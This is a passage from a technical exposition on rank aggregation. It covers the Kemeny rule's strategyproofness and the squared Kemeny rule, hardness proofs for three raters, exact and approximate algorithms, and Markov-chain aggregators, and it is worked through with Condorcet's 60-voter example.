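Lederer shows that strategyproofness conflicts with two basic conditions. *Anonymity* means that it does not matter who cast which ballot. *Unanimity* means that if every voter prefers X to Y, then X ranks above Y in the output. With five or more candidates, no anonymous and unanimous rule is strategyproof when the number of voters is even. With exactly four candidates, the same result holds when the number of voters is a multiple of four.

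Lederer found the core of the proof by computer, encoding the conditions for five candidates and two voters as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses. A solver showed in under a minute that the formula cannot be satisfied. A second run gave the same result for four candidates and four voters. Short arguments extend these cases to more candidates, by adding new ones at the bottom of every ballot, and to more voters, by replacing each voter with several copies. A written-out proof of the first case takes more than 20 pages, so the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL verified the whole theorem.

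The restriction on voter numbers is partly necessary, since some rules meet all three conditions for four candidates and three or five voters. The Kemeny rule still isn't strategyproof in these cases, because it always returns the majority order when there is one, and Lederer also proves that no strategyproof rule for four candidates and three or more voters can do this.

Five voters are enough for an example:

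| Voter | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | C, D, A, B |
| 3 | D, B, A, C |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | A, D, C, B |

If all five are honest, the Kemeny ranking is D, A, B, C, which is at distance 4 from the fourth voter's true ranking. If she submits C, B, D, A instead, the ranking C, D, A, B becomes optimal, and it is only 3 away from her true ranking. (Two other rankings tie with it, so the lie pays only if the tie-breaking order favours C. For a different order, renaming the candidates produces a similar example.)

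Some lies never work. According to Lederer, Bossert and Sprumont proved in 2014 that the Kemeny rule is always *betweenness-strategyproof*: a voter cannot obtain a ranking that lies between her true ranking and the honest output. A short calculation shows why. Let v be her true ranking, r the honest output and s a ranking between them, so that d(v, r) = d(v, s) + d(s, r). If she submits v′ instead of v, the difference K(s) − K(r) changes by

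d(v′, s) + d(s, r) − d(v′, r)

This is never negative, because going from v′ to r by way of s can't be shorter than going directly. So no lie can reduce r's lead over s. Any other ranking reverses at least one preference that v and r share, so a voter who lies successfully must give up at least one pair that the honest output already ordered her way. In the example, the fourth voter gives up B over C to gain C over D and C over A.

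With up to three candidates and suitable tie-breaking, the Kemeny rule is fully strategyproof, but this depends on measuring a voter's success by the distance between the output and their true ranking. Ten of the 60 voters rank C, A, B. If everyone votes honestly, the output is B, C, A, which puts their last choice first. If three of the ten submit A, C, B instead, C's margin over A drops from 10 to 4, and the Kemeny ranking becomes A, B, C. Both outputs are at distance 2 from the three voters' true ranking, so by Lederer's measure they have gained nothing. But if the top candidate gets a job, it now goes to their second choice instead of their last.

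Lederer measures how much a voter can gain by lying with the *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which a lie can multiply the number of pairs of candidates on which the output agrees with her true ranking. For m ≥ 4 candidates, the Kemeny rule's ratio lies between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2. With ten candidates the ratio is between 35 and 45, so in some profile the output agrees with a voter on only one of the 45 pairs if she votes honestly and on at least 35 if she lies.

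This is a worst case, and the ratio does not measure how often such profiles occur or how easily a voter could recognise one. Borda's rule does worse, with an infinite ratio for three or more candidates, because a voter whose honest ballot gets her no pairs may still gain some by lying. Under the Kemeny rule, a voter in that position can't change the output. Among the rules Lederer studies, the *Minimal Compromise rule* has the lowest ratio, m − 2. It sorts candidates by the worst position any voter gives them. A single hostile voter can therefore send any candidate to the bottom, perhaps tied with others, so a low incentive ratio is not enough to recommend a rule.

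### When 51 per cent get everything

If more than half the raters submit the same ranking, that ranking matches the majority preference on every pair, so it is the Kemeny ranking. The other raters have no influence, even if they are 49 per cent of the total and all agree with one another. This follows from the Condorcet condition, so anyone who accepts Young and Levenglick's axioms has to accept it.

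When one ranking has more than half the total weight, the Kemeny rule returns that ranking and ignores the others. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, accept this for elections and for estimating a true order, but think it disqualifies the rule for other uses. In their example, a user of a hotel website wants to sort by price, reviews and location with weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, but the Kemeny rule would sort by price alone.

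They propose to minimise the sum of the squared distances, which is the "mean" option that Kemeny offered in 1959 and that Young and Levenglick rejected. The effect is easiest to see with two input rankings that disagree on d pairs. Let the first have weight w, and consider an output that sides against it on x of those pairs and against the other on d − x. The two objectives are:

- Kemeny: wx + (1 − w)(d − x)
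- Squared Kemeny: wx² + (1 − w)(d − x)²

Suppose two rankings disagree on d pairs, the first has weight w and the second 1 − w, and the output disagrees with the first on x of those pairs. The Kemeny objective is linear in x, so it is smallest at x = 0 or x = d, and the rule returns the ranking with more weight. The squared objective is smallest at x = (1 − w)d, so the output agrees with each ranking on a share of the disputed pairs equal to that ranking's weight, up to rounding. For six hotels in New Haven, the rankings by price and by user score disagreed on ten pairs. With 70 per cent of the weight on price, the squared rule's output agreed with the price ranking on seven of those pairs and with the user-score ranking on three.

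Lederer and colleagues call this property *2-Rankings-Proportionality*. They prove that the squared Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies it along with neutrality, consistency and *continuity*, which means that a large enough group can always outweigh a smaller one. The theorem resembles Young and Levenglick's, with proportionality in place of the Condorcet condition. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether a majority should prevail on each pair or each input should have influence in proportion to its weight.

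The Kemeny and squared rules can produce very different rankings even when no input has a majority of the weight. Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities by income per head (weight 40 per cent), air quality (30) and sunshine (30). In the Kemeny ranking they report, the top seven cities are the seven richest, in order of income. The squared rule moves Zurich, which is 23rd for sunshine, from third to tenth, and Dubai, the sunniest, from 11th to fifth. But the two rules agree for Condorcet's 60 voters. Both choose B, C, A, which has the smallest sum of squares at 142, followed by B, A, C at 162.

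With more than two inputs, proportionality is only approximate. If a ranking has weight α, its distance from the squared rule's output is at most √((1 − α)/α) times the maximum distance. This bound is 50 per cent of the maximum when α is 80 per cent, but it rules nothing out when α is 50 per cent or less, because it is then at least the maximum. A separate bound shows that, when there are many candidates, the rule can't completely reverse a ranking with more than a quarter of the weight. With six candidates, Lederer and colleagues found that it can still reverse a ranking with about 17 per cent of the weight.

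The squared rule violates the Condorcet condition and does not always rank a Condorcet winner first, as the earlier example with five raters showed. It also violates betweenness-strategyproofness, even with three candidates, so a voter can sometimes improve the output by lying without losing any pair she had won.

The majority margins also aren't enough to compute the squared rule. If one rater submits A, B, C, both rules return that ranking. Adding two raters with the opposite rankings A, B, C and C, B, A leaves every margin the same, so the Kemeny ranking doesn't change. But the squared rule now returns a tie between B, A, C and A, C, B. Each agrees with the C, B, A rater on one of the three pairs, in proportion to that rater's third of the weight.

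## The cost of computing a Kemeny ranking

Any one ranking's total disagreement is easy to compute from the pairwise counts, but finding the ranking with the smallest total is hard because m candidates have m! possible rankings. Ten candidates have 3,628,800, which a computer can check in moments. Twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 77 years.

Better methods avoid most of this work, but every known method that always finds a Kemeny ranking becomes very slow on some large inputs. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, though nobody has proved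 it.

### Hardness with few raters

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Their proof lets the number of raters grow with the number of candidates, so the problem might have been easy for a few raters. That case matters for metasearch, which combines a few search engines' rankings of a great many pages. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with elections, which have many voters and few candidates.

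With one or two raters, any ballot is a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that finding one is NP-hard with four raters. They start from the feedback arc set problem, the task of removing a graph's cycles by reversing as few arrows as possible. They add a new candidate in the middle of every arrow, so that an arrow from X to Y becomes one arrow from X to the midpoint and another from the midpoint to Y. Four ballots can reproduce this graph. Two of them rank each original candidate above the midpoints of its outgoing arrows, and put all other pairs in opposite orders. The other two rank each midpoint above the candidate its arrow leads to, and also put all other pairs in opposite orders. Every half-arrow then has a margin of 2, and all other pairs tie. Adding pairs of opposite ballots, which cancel out, extends the result to every larger even number of raters.

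This proof needs ties, which an odd number of raters can't produce. With an odd number, every pair of candidates has an arrow, including pairs that were unconnected in the original graph, so a proof for this case has to ensure that the extra arrows don't affect the answer. A graph with an arrow between every two points is called a *tournament*. Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked in 1992 whether feedback arc set is still hard on tournaments, and Alon proved 14 years later that it is. Conitzer found a simpler proof soon afterwards.

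That showed the Kemeny problem is hard when the number of raters is odd, but not for any particular odd number. In 2019, Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven ballots can produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments, which left the question open only for three and five. According to Peters, the same approach can't work for three, because some of Conitzer's tournaments are not the majority graph of any three ballots.

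Peters and Madarasi independently proved in July 2026 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for three raters. Adding pairs of opposite ballots extends the result to every larger odd number. The problem is now known to be easy for one or two raters and hard for every fixed number from three up. Both proofs use profiles in which the raters split 2 to 1 on every pair of candidates. The Slater rule chooses the same rankings on these profiles, so it is also NP-hard for three raters. Peters notes that the same is true of the squared Kemeny rule.

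### Turning a cut into a ranking

Peters starts from the *maximum cut* problem, which is NP-hard. Given a network of points joined by lines, the task is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Peters then converts any such network into three ballots whose Kemeny rankings give the best division.

Each point of the network becomes six candidates, A to F. The majority prefers the earlier letter in every pair, with three exceptions: D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Three ballots are enough to produce these majorities:

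| Rater | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, E, F, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, D, F, A, C, E |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B, F |

These majorities contain the cycles ABD, BCE and CDF, no two of which share a majority. Any ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle, so at least three in total. Only two of the 720 possible orders overrule exactly three: ABCDEF, which stands for "left", and DAEBFC, which stands for "right".

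Each line of the network adds two more candidates. One can be placed in the ranking without extra disagreement only if at least one end of the line is on the left, and the other only if at least one end is on the right. When a line runs between the groups, both candidates can be placed this way. When both its ends are on the same side, one of the two adds extra disagreement. The more lines a division cuts, the lower the total disagreement, so a Kemeny ranking gives a maximum cut.

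In the full construction, each of the six letters stands for a block of candidates so large that breaking up the "left" or "right" order of any point would add more disagreements than all the line candidates together could remove.

OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, working alone, found a proof for five raters in about 6 hours and 45 minutes. It then used that proof and notes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find one for three raters in roughly four hours. Peters and the two models simplified the three-rater proof, and Peters then verified it in the proof-checking language Lean with the help of Claude models.

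### Naming the winner and checking the result

An election may need only the winner, but finding the winner is no easier than finding the minimum total number of disagreements. To decide whether A comes first in some Kemeny ranking, we could ask, for every number k, whether any ranking has at most k disagreements and whether any such ranking puts A first. A is a winner if both answers change from no to yes at the same k.

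Each of these questions is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a "yes" is easy to confirm from an example. The class Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could get answers to one list of such questions, all chosen in advance. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved that finding a Kemeny winner is among the hardest problems in this class. Madarasi shows that this is still true with three raters, which Peters had thought likely but did not prove. It is equally hard to decide whether some Kemeny ranking, or every one, places X above Y.

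Checking that a published ranking is optimal is also hard. A better ranking is enough to show that the published one is not optimal, because disagreements are easy to count. But Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that checking optimality is *coNP-complete*, so short proofs of optimality probably do not exist for every profile. Madarasi extended this result to three raters. This is a problem for elections, where the losers should be able to check the count.

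### The two-thirds threshold

If, for every pair of items, more than two-thirds of the raters agree on which ranks higher, the Kemeny ranking is easy to compute. Majorities that large can't form a cycle, so the majority order is the only Kemeny ranking, and the pairwise counts are enough to find it.

Madarasi proves that the two-thirds threshold is exact. For any fixed number of raters from three up, the problem is NP-hard if the guaranteed majority on each pair is two-thirds or less. With 60 raters, the problem is easy if every majority has at least 41 votes, but it can be hard if every pair splits 40 to 20. With four raters, majorities of three on every pair are enough to make it easy, but with three raters, every pair must be unanimous.

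The threshold applies to the smallest majority, so a single close pair removes the guarantee. The profile may still be easy to solve, and most real profiles are much easier than those in the hardness proofs.

### Exact methods

*Dynamic programming over subsets* finds the best order for every small group of candidates and builds up to the full set. Let f(S) be the smallest total margin that any ranking of the candidates in S must overrule. If c comes first in that ranking, it overrules the margin of every member of S who beats c. The rest should then be in their own best order, whatever c is. So

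f(S) = the minimum, over all c in S, of [margins by which members of S beat c] + f(S without c)

Among Condorcet's 60 voters, A beats B by 6, B beats C by 24 and C beats A by 10. A ranking of only two candidates can always follow the majority, so f is 0 for every pair. With all three candidates, putting A first overrides a majority of 10, putting B first overrides one of 6, and putting C first overrides one of 24. B therefore comes first, followed by C and then A, because C beats A.

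With 20 candidates, this method considers 1,048,576 subsets instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra candidate and passes a billion at 30 candidates, so memory soon runs out. The number of raters hardly matters, because the method uses only the margins.

Other exact methods are slow only when the raters disagree a lot. If no pair ties and the majorities contain a cycle, they contain a cycle of three candidates. A program can try reversing each of the three majorities in that cycle, look for another cycle in each result, and abandon a branch once the reversed margins add up to more than a limit k. Each reversal adds at least 1 to that total, so there are at most 3ᵏ branches, however many candidates there are. This is a simple *parameterised algorithm*, meaning its running time grows exponentially only in a chosen quantity, here the total overruled margin.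 Betzler and colleagues developed more refined ones for the Kemeny rule in 2009.

For larger problems, the usual choice is *integer programming*. A variable x(A,B) equals 1 if the output ranks A above B and 0 if it does not. The program minimises the total number of disagreements subject to two conditions:

- x(A,B) + x(B,A) = 1 for every pair
- x(A,B) + x(B,C) + x(C,A) ≥ 1 for every three candidates, taken in either direction around the cycle

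The second condition rules out cycles. If all three variables were 0, B would be above A, C above B and A above C. A solver usually begins by letting the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the total disagreement. It then forces the variables to whole numbers, case by case, until it finds a ranking with the least total disagreement.

Ali and Meila (2011), in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, found the optimum this way for every profile they tested, including web searches with up to 348 results. They note that proving optimality is valuable in elections because it removes suspicion about the choice of method. But 100 candidates require 323,400 cycle conditions, and 1,000 require 332 million. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, report that a commercial solver's running time becomes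 unreasonable and unstable from about 100 candidates.

### Settling pairs in advance

If every candidate in one group beats every candidate outside it head-to-head, the extended Condorcet criterion lets a program rank the two groups separately and join the results. Two groups of ten have about 7.3 million possible rankings in total, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for all 20 candidates together.

Other rules determine the order of individual pairs. Suppose a majority prefers X to Y, but a ranking places Y above X with some candidates in between. We can move Y down to just below X, which loses Y's margins over the candidates in between, or move X up to just above Y, which loses their margins over X. Both moves gain X's margin over Y. If at least one of them reduces the total disagreement for every possible set of candidates in between, then every Kemeny ranking places X above Y.

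Milosz and Hamel published a test of this kind in 2020, which averages the losses from the two moves. Phung and Hamel improve it by using whichever weighted average gives the smallest loss. Writing δ(X,Y) for X's margin over Y, which is negative if Y wins, their condition is

δ(X,Y) > the minimum, over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, of the sum over Z of max(0, α·δ(Y,Z) + (1 − α)·δ(Z,X))

where Z runs over all the candidates that could lie between Y and X. Each pair that the test settles can shorten this list for other pairs, so the program repeats the test until it settles nothing new.

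The improved test solves Condorcet's 60-voter profile completely. C beats A by 10, and only B could lie between them. Starting from A, B, C, moving A to the bottom loses 6 and moving C to the top loses 24. The smaller loss is less than 10, so C must rank above A. The older test can't settle this pair because it uses the average of the two losses, 15, which is more than 10. For B and C, the margin is 24 and the smaller loss is 6, so B must rank above C. B therefore ranks above A, although the majority prefers A to B.

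Phung and Hamel combined these tests with splitting and integer programming, and ran the combined method on a laptop using real profiles from the PrefLib database with up to 1,080 candidates. All but four of the more than 5,300 profiles took less than the 300 seconds they allowed the solver. On one group of 600 profiles, which averaged about 300 candidates, a standard solver took about 27 seconds on average to build and solve the integer programs, while the new method took about half a second, including preparation.

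Candidates are harder to split into small groups when the ballots are random. Phung and Hamel generated profiles of 500 candidates and ten raters from the *Mallows model*, in which a ranking's probability falls exponentially with its Kendall tau distance from a true order. When raters correctly ordered neighbours in the true order 54 per cent of the time, the tests reduced the average size of the largest group from 206 candidates to 39. At 51 per cent, the tests still settled 95 per cent of the pairs, but the largest group contained 498 of the 500 candidates, because a few unsettled pairs can hold a group together, depending on where they fall.

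### Approximations with guarantees

When an exact answer takes too long, a fast method may still guarantee a total disagreement within some multiple of the minimum. The simplest such method is to return the ballot closest to all the others. Let K* be the minimum total, reached by a Kemeny ranking k. Some ballot r is at a distance of at most K*/n from k, since that is the average for the n ballots. Going from r to any other ballot by way of k can't be shorter than going directly, so r's total distance is at most

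K* + (n − 2) × K*/n = (2 − 2/n) × K*

With three raters, a ballot chosen at random has a total distance from the three ballots that is, on average, at most a third above the optimum. The ballot with the smallest total must do at least as well. Both guarantees hold even on the profiles that Peters and Madarasi use to prove hardness.

Another method replaces the Kendall tau distance with the *Spearman footrule distance*, which adds up how far each candidate's position differs between two rankings. Between A, B, C and C, A, B, the footrule distance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and the Kendall tau distance is 2. Diaconis and Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule distance F is never less than the Kendall tau distance K and never more than twice it. If f is the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance, then

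K(f) ≤ F(f) ≤ F(k) ≤ 2K(k)

The first and last steps use Diaconis and Graham's inequality, and the middle one holds because f minimizes the footrule total. So f's disagreement is at most twice the minimum.

The footrule ranking is much easier to compute, because the cost of placing a candidate in a position does not depend on where the others go. Dwork and colleagues treat it as a matching problem: assign each candidate to one position at the lowest total cost. These are the costs for the 60 voters:

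| Candidate | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 48 | 58 |
| B | 51 | 29 | 69 |
| C | 67 | 43 | 53 |

The assignment with the lowest total footrule distance is A, B, C, at 62 + 29 + 53 = 144. The Kemeny ranking B, C, A has a total of 152. The two distances give different best rankings here because A, B, C is at footrule distance 4 from both C, B, A and C, A, B, while its Kendall tau distances from them are 3 and 2. Standard matching algorithms find the best footrule ranking in polynomial time when the lists are complete, but Dwork and colleagues report that with partial lists this problem is NP-hard too.

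*KwikSort*, by Ailon, Charikar and Newman, adapts a standard sorting algorithm. It picks a candidate at random as the pivot, puts everyone who beats the pivot above it and everyone else below it, and then sorts each part the same way. For the 60 voters, pivot A gives C, A, B; pivot B gives A, B, C; and pivot C gives B, C, A. When no pair ties, the method overrules a majority for X over Y only if Y beats the pivot and the pivot beats X, so that the three form a cycle. Every ranking must overrule some majority in that cycle, which keeps KwikSort's total to at most twice the minimum on average. Ailon, Charikar and Newman also proved that the better of KwikSort and a random ballot has an expected total at most 11/7 of the minimum.

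Borda's rule has a weaker guarantee. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) reports an approximation factor of 5 for ranking candidates from fewest to most total votes against them, which is the Borda order.

| Method | Ranking of the 60 voters | Disagreements | Guaranteed multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
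| Closest ballot | B, C, A | 76 | 2 − 2/n |
| Footrule matching | A, B, C | 80 | 2 |
| KwikSort | depends on the pivot | 83.3 on average | 2 on average |
| Borda | B, A, C | 86 | 5 |

These guarantees are weaker than they look when raters disagree a lot. For the 60 voters, the worst possible ranking has 104 disagreements, only 1.37 times the minimum of 76, so every ranking is within a factor of 2 of the best. The same is true whenever three raters split every pair 2 to 1. Each pair then adds either one or two disagreements to a ranking's total, so no ranking has more than twice the disagreements of another. A factor of 2 is useful mainly when the raters largely agree, and those profiles are often easy to solve exactly.

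Stronger guarantees are possible. In 2007, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*. For any fixed ε above 0, it finds a ranking with at most 1 + ε times the minimum disagreement, in time polynomial in the number of candidates. Setting ε to 0.01, for example, guarantees a ranking within 1 per cent of the optimum. But the running time rises so steeply as ε shrinks that the scheme is mainly of theoretical interest.

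### Local Kemenization

Dwork and colleagues proposed a quick way to improve the output of any other method. They call a ranking *locally Kemeny optimal* if no swap of two neighbours reduces its total disagreement. Every Kemeny ranking has this property, but so do many others. Their procedure, *local Kemenization*, turns a given ranking into a locally optimal one:

1. Start a new list with the top candidate of the given ranking.
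2. Add the next candidate at the bottom of the list.
3. While a majority prefers the new candidate to the one directly above it, swap the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the candidates are in the list.

The Borda ranking for the 60 voters is B, A, C, so the list starts with B. A joins below B and moves up because A beats B by 33 to 27. C then joins at the bottom and stays there because B beats C by 42 to 18. The result is A, B, C, which has 80 disagreements, compared with 86 for the Borda ranking.

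In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, Borda's rule ranks Paul first although Peter beats him by 41 to 40. Local Kemenization moves Peter above Paul and leaves Jack last. It always corrects this kind of error, because every locally optimal ranking satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion. The proof is the same as for Kemeny rankings, since it only requires swapping two neighbours.

Dwork and colleagues wanted this property as a defence against web spam. If most search engines rank the good pages above a spam page, the combined ranking does too. The procedure also reverses a pair from the original ranking only when a majority supports the change, so it never increases the total disagreement. The order it gives to the top 100 results does not depend on anything lower down, which helps when only those results matter. In their metasearch experiments, the procedure reduced the distance measures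 by around 1 to 3 per cent.

But the result depends on the starting ranking. Local Kemenization leaves C, A, B unchanged, with 94 disagreements, because C beats A and A beats B. Starting from C, B, A, it produces the Kemeny ranking B, C, A.

Local optimality also does not guarantee a low total number of disagreements. Dwork and colleagues show this with partial lists, but two complete ballots are enough. Suppose one rater submits C, D, A, B, the other submits D, B, C, A, and the starting order is A, B, C, D. Each pair of neighbours in that order ties, so the procedure makes no swaps. The result has nine disagreements, while either ballot has three, and it places A above D although both raters prefer D. With m candidates, the same pattern produces m − 1 times the minimum disagreement. Local Kemenization is worth applying to a reasonable ranking, but it cannot be relied on to fix a bad one.

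A stronger form of local search can move a candidate any distance in one step. Starting from the ranking A, B, C in the 60-voter example, it moves A to the bottom. This overrules A's 6-vote majority over B but satisfies C's 10-vote majority over A, and the result, B, C, A, is the Kemeny ranking.

### Which methods work in practice

Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on 49 sets of rankings. These included results from four search engines for each of 37 queries, 16 rankings of 59 skiers, and synthetic ballots from the Mallows model and other sources. They recorded each algorithm's running time and the total disagreement of its output.

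Very few of the algorithms were worth choosing. Borda's rule was by far the fastest of those that came reasonably close to the optimum. Local search was slower, but it usually came within a tiny fraction of the optimum and still ran much faster than integer programming. On the web searches it was 100 to 1,000 times faster, and its rankings had on average at most 0.05 per cent more disagreement than the minimum. *Branch and bound*, which builds rankings from the top and drops those that cannot lead to a good result, did about as well when Ali and Meila limited its memory. Most of the other algorithms took as long as these and gave worse rankings.

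On the web searches, a single run of local search found the optimum about half the time. Ali and Meila suggest running it from several starting points and keeping the best result. They estimate that five runs would all miss the optimum in one case out of 32. That assumes the runs fail independently, which is optimistic when they all search the same profile.

How much the choice of algorithm mattered depended on how far the raters agreed. Ali and Meila distinguish three regimes.

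With *strong consensus*, the ballots cluster around one ranking. Borda's rule is recommended here because many methods find that ranking and slower ones do no better. The individual ballots can still be noisy. In one such case, raters correctly ordered two items adjacent in the true ranking only 52.5 per cent of the time, but the consensus was strong because there were at least 100 raters.

With *weak consensus*, the raters agree on part of the ranking, typically the top, and a better algorithm can noticeably reduce the disagreement. The skiing and web search data showed weak consensus. Ali and Meila give conflicting figures for the possible gain. They say that Borda's rule was never more than 2.5 per cent above the optimum, but also that better methods can improve the total by up to 10 to 12 per cent.

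With *no consensus*, the ballots are close to random or come from groups with opposing views. Finding the exact optimum is then hardest and least useful, because very different rankings have almost the same total disagreement with the ballots, and one new ballot can change which is best. In one synthetic profile with 50 candidates and 100 raters, the true order behind the ballots had about 6 per cent more disagreement than the best ranking the algorithms found, so minimising disagreement was mostly fitting noise. For an election that must produce a result, Ali and Meila recommend a fast, simple rule. If the aim is only to summarise opinion, they would report that no single ranking does so and look for groups of raters who agree among themselves.

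They also propose a quick test of whether a slower algorithm is worth running. The test divides the Borda ranking's total disagreement by the sum of the minority counts, which is a lower bound for every ranking. If the ratio is close to 1, a slower algorithm can reduce the total only slightly. The ratio was below 1.02 for all their synthetic profiles and higher for the skiing and web search data. For Condorcet's 60 voters it is 86/70, or about 1.23, and the Kemeny ranking lowers the total from 86 to 76. But a high ratio does not guarantee an improvement, because a cycle can keep every ranking well above the lower bound.

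The ratio is close to 1 both when the raters agree strongly and when they hardly agree. To tell these cases apart, Ali and Meila suggest drawing random samples of the ballots and applying Borda's rule to each. If the order changes a lot from sample to sample, there is no consensus.

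## Markov-chain aggregators: ranking by a random walk

Markov-chain aggregators rank candidates by a random walk that moves from a candidate towards others that raters place higher. The more time the walk spends on a candidate, the higher that candidate ranks. Dwork and colleagues proposed four of these aggregators, called MC1 to MC4, and say that they "do not optimize any obvious criteria". In contrast, footrule matching, KwikSort and the other fast methods covered so far are all designed to keep the total disagreement low.

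### One step at a time

A *Markov chain* is a process that moves among a fixed set of states, where the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In rank aggregation, the states are the candidates. MC3 is the easiest of the four chains to follow with Condorcet's 60 voters. Each step from A begins by drawing one of the 60 ballots and one of the three candidates at random. If the ballot ranks the drawn candidate above A, the chain moves to that candidate. Otherwise it stays on A.

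Of the 60 voters, 27 place B above A, and B comes up in one draw out of three, so the probability of moving from A to B is 27/60 × 1/3 = 27/180. The *transition matrix* lists all such probabilities, with one row for each starting point:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118/180 | 27/180 | 35/180 |
| B | 33/180 | 129/180 | 18/180 |
| C | 25/180 | 42/180 | 113/180 |

Each row adds up to 1. Multiplying the current probabilities by the matrix gives the probabilities one step later. If the walk starts on A, they develop like this:

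| Steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.150 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.484 | 0.251 | 0.265 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.373 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0.324 | 0.398 | 0.277 |

After that, the probabilities hardly change. They settle on the *stationary distribution*, the probabilities x that another step leaves unchanged, so x = xP for a transition matrix P. A walk that started on B or C would settle on the same values, which are also the fraction of time the walk spends on each candidate in the long run.

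There is no need to simulate the walk to find them. In the long run, the walk must arrive at each candidate as often as it leaves. Writing a, b and c for the three shares and multiplying through by 180, this gives

- for A: 62a = 33b + 25c
- for B: 51b = 27a + 42c

The first equation gives c = (62a − 33b)/25. Putting this into the second gives 2661b = 3279a, so b is about 1.232a and c about 0.853a. Since the shares add up to 1, A gets 0.324, B 0.399 and C 0.277. MC3 therefore ranks the candidates B, A, C, as Borda's rule does, while the Kemeny ranking is B, C, A.

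### Strong and weak opponents

MC3 ranks A above C although C beats A by 35 to 25. This happens because the walk spends about 40 per cent of its time at B, and from there it is nearly twice as likely to move to A as to C, since 33 voters prefer A to B and only 18 prefer C to B.

The balance equations show the general principle. Under MC3 with complete rankings,

share of X = (sum over the other candidates Y of share of Y × votes for X over Y) / (total votes against X)

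A vote for X over Y therefore counts in proportion to Y's own share, whereas Borda's rule gives every such vote the same value. Dwork and colleagues compare the ballots to tournaments within a league, where a sensible ranking gives more credit for wins against strong players. The balance equations determine all the shares at once, so the definition is not circular even though each candidate's strength depends on everyone else's.

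### The four chains

The chains differ in how they choose the next candidate. In the formulas below, m is the number of candidates, n is the number of raters, and v(Y, X) is the number of raters who place Y above X. Each formula is for complete ballots and gives the probability of moving from X to a different candidate Y. The walk stays on X with the remaining probability.

- **MC1** pools the names of all candidates that each rater places at or above X, keeping repeats, and draws one name from the pool. The probability is v(Y, X) divided by the sum of X's positions on all the ballots.
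- **MC2** draws a ballot, then draws one of the candidates placed at or above X on that ballot. The probability is 1/n times the sum of 1/(X's position), taken over the ballots that place Y above X.
- **MC3** draws a ballot, then draws any candidate on it, and moves only if that candidate is above X. The probability is v(Y, X)/(mn).
- **MC4** draws any candidate and moves only if a majority places that candidate above X. The probability is 1/m if Y beats X and 0 otherwise.

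For the 60 voters, the four stationary distributions are:

| Chain | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.295 | B, A, C |
| MC2 | 0.345 | 0.365 | 0.289 | B, A, C |
| MC3 | 0.324 | 0.399 | 0.277 | B, A, C |
| MC4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | three-way tie |

So none of the four produces the Kemeny ranking. The order B, A, C has 86 disagreements with the ballots, ten more than B, C, A.

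MC4 ends in a tie because it ignores margins. From A the walk can go only to C, from C only to B, and from B only to A, each time with probability 1/3. B's 24-vote majority over C has the same effect as A's 6-vote majority over B. Freund and Williamson (2018) point out in *Rank Aggregation* that every three-candidate cycle leaves MC4 with a complete tie, which the user must break arbitrarily. Ties can also be common with more candidates. In *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking*, Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025) used the chains in a program that predicts rankings with ties. MC4 often produced one clear leading group and put the rest into a few broad groups. On datasets with many items, the other three chains tended to produce too few ties.

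With complete rankings, a candidate's MC1 share is proportional to its MC3 share times its average position. B's average position is 1.85 and C's is 2.12, so their shares are closer together under MC1 than under MC3. MC1 depends on the repeated names in its pool. *Nonuniform Vote Aggregation Algorithms* (Farnoud, Touri and Milenkovic, 2012) gives a version in which each name enters the pool only once, however many raters support it. Among the 60 voters, every candidate is above every other on at least one ballot, so that version moves to each candidate with probability 1/3 and all three tie.

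Of the four chains, only MC2 needs more than pairwise counts when the ballots are complete. (Wang and colleagues write that MC1 and MC3 need the rankings too, but a candidate's positions add up to the number of ballots plus the pairwise votes against it, so the counts are enough.) For example, if one rater submits A, B, C and the other C, B, A, every pair is level, so MC1 and MC3 tie all three candidates. MC2 gives A and C 0.375 each and B only 0.25. It favours candidates with strong support from some raters over one whom everyone puts in the middle. Dwork and colleagues write that MC2 arguably represents sizeable minorities better than the other chains, and that it protects specialist views. Someone looking for a compromise candidate would consider the same behaviour a fault.

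Users can also design their own chains. Farnoud and colleagues changed MC3's probabilities so that differences near the top of a ballot can count for more than differences near the bottom, whereas the Kendall tau distance counts them equally.

### What a single step gives

Three of the chains extend simpler rules. The connection is visible when the walk starts at a candidate chosen uniformly at random and stops after one step.

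Under MC3, the probability of finding the walk on X is then

(1/m²) × (1 + 2b/n)

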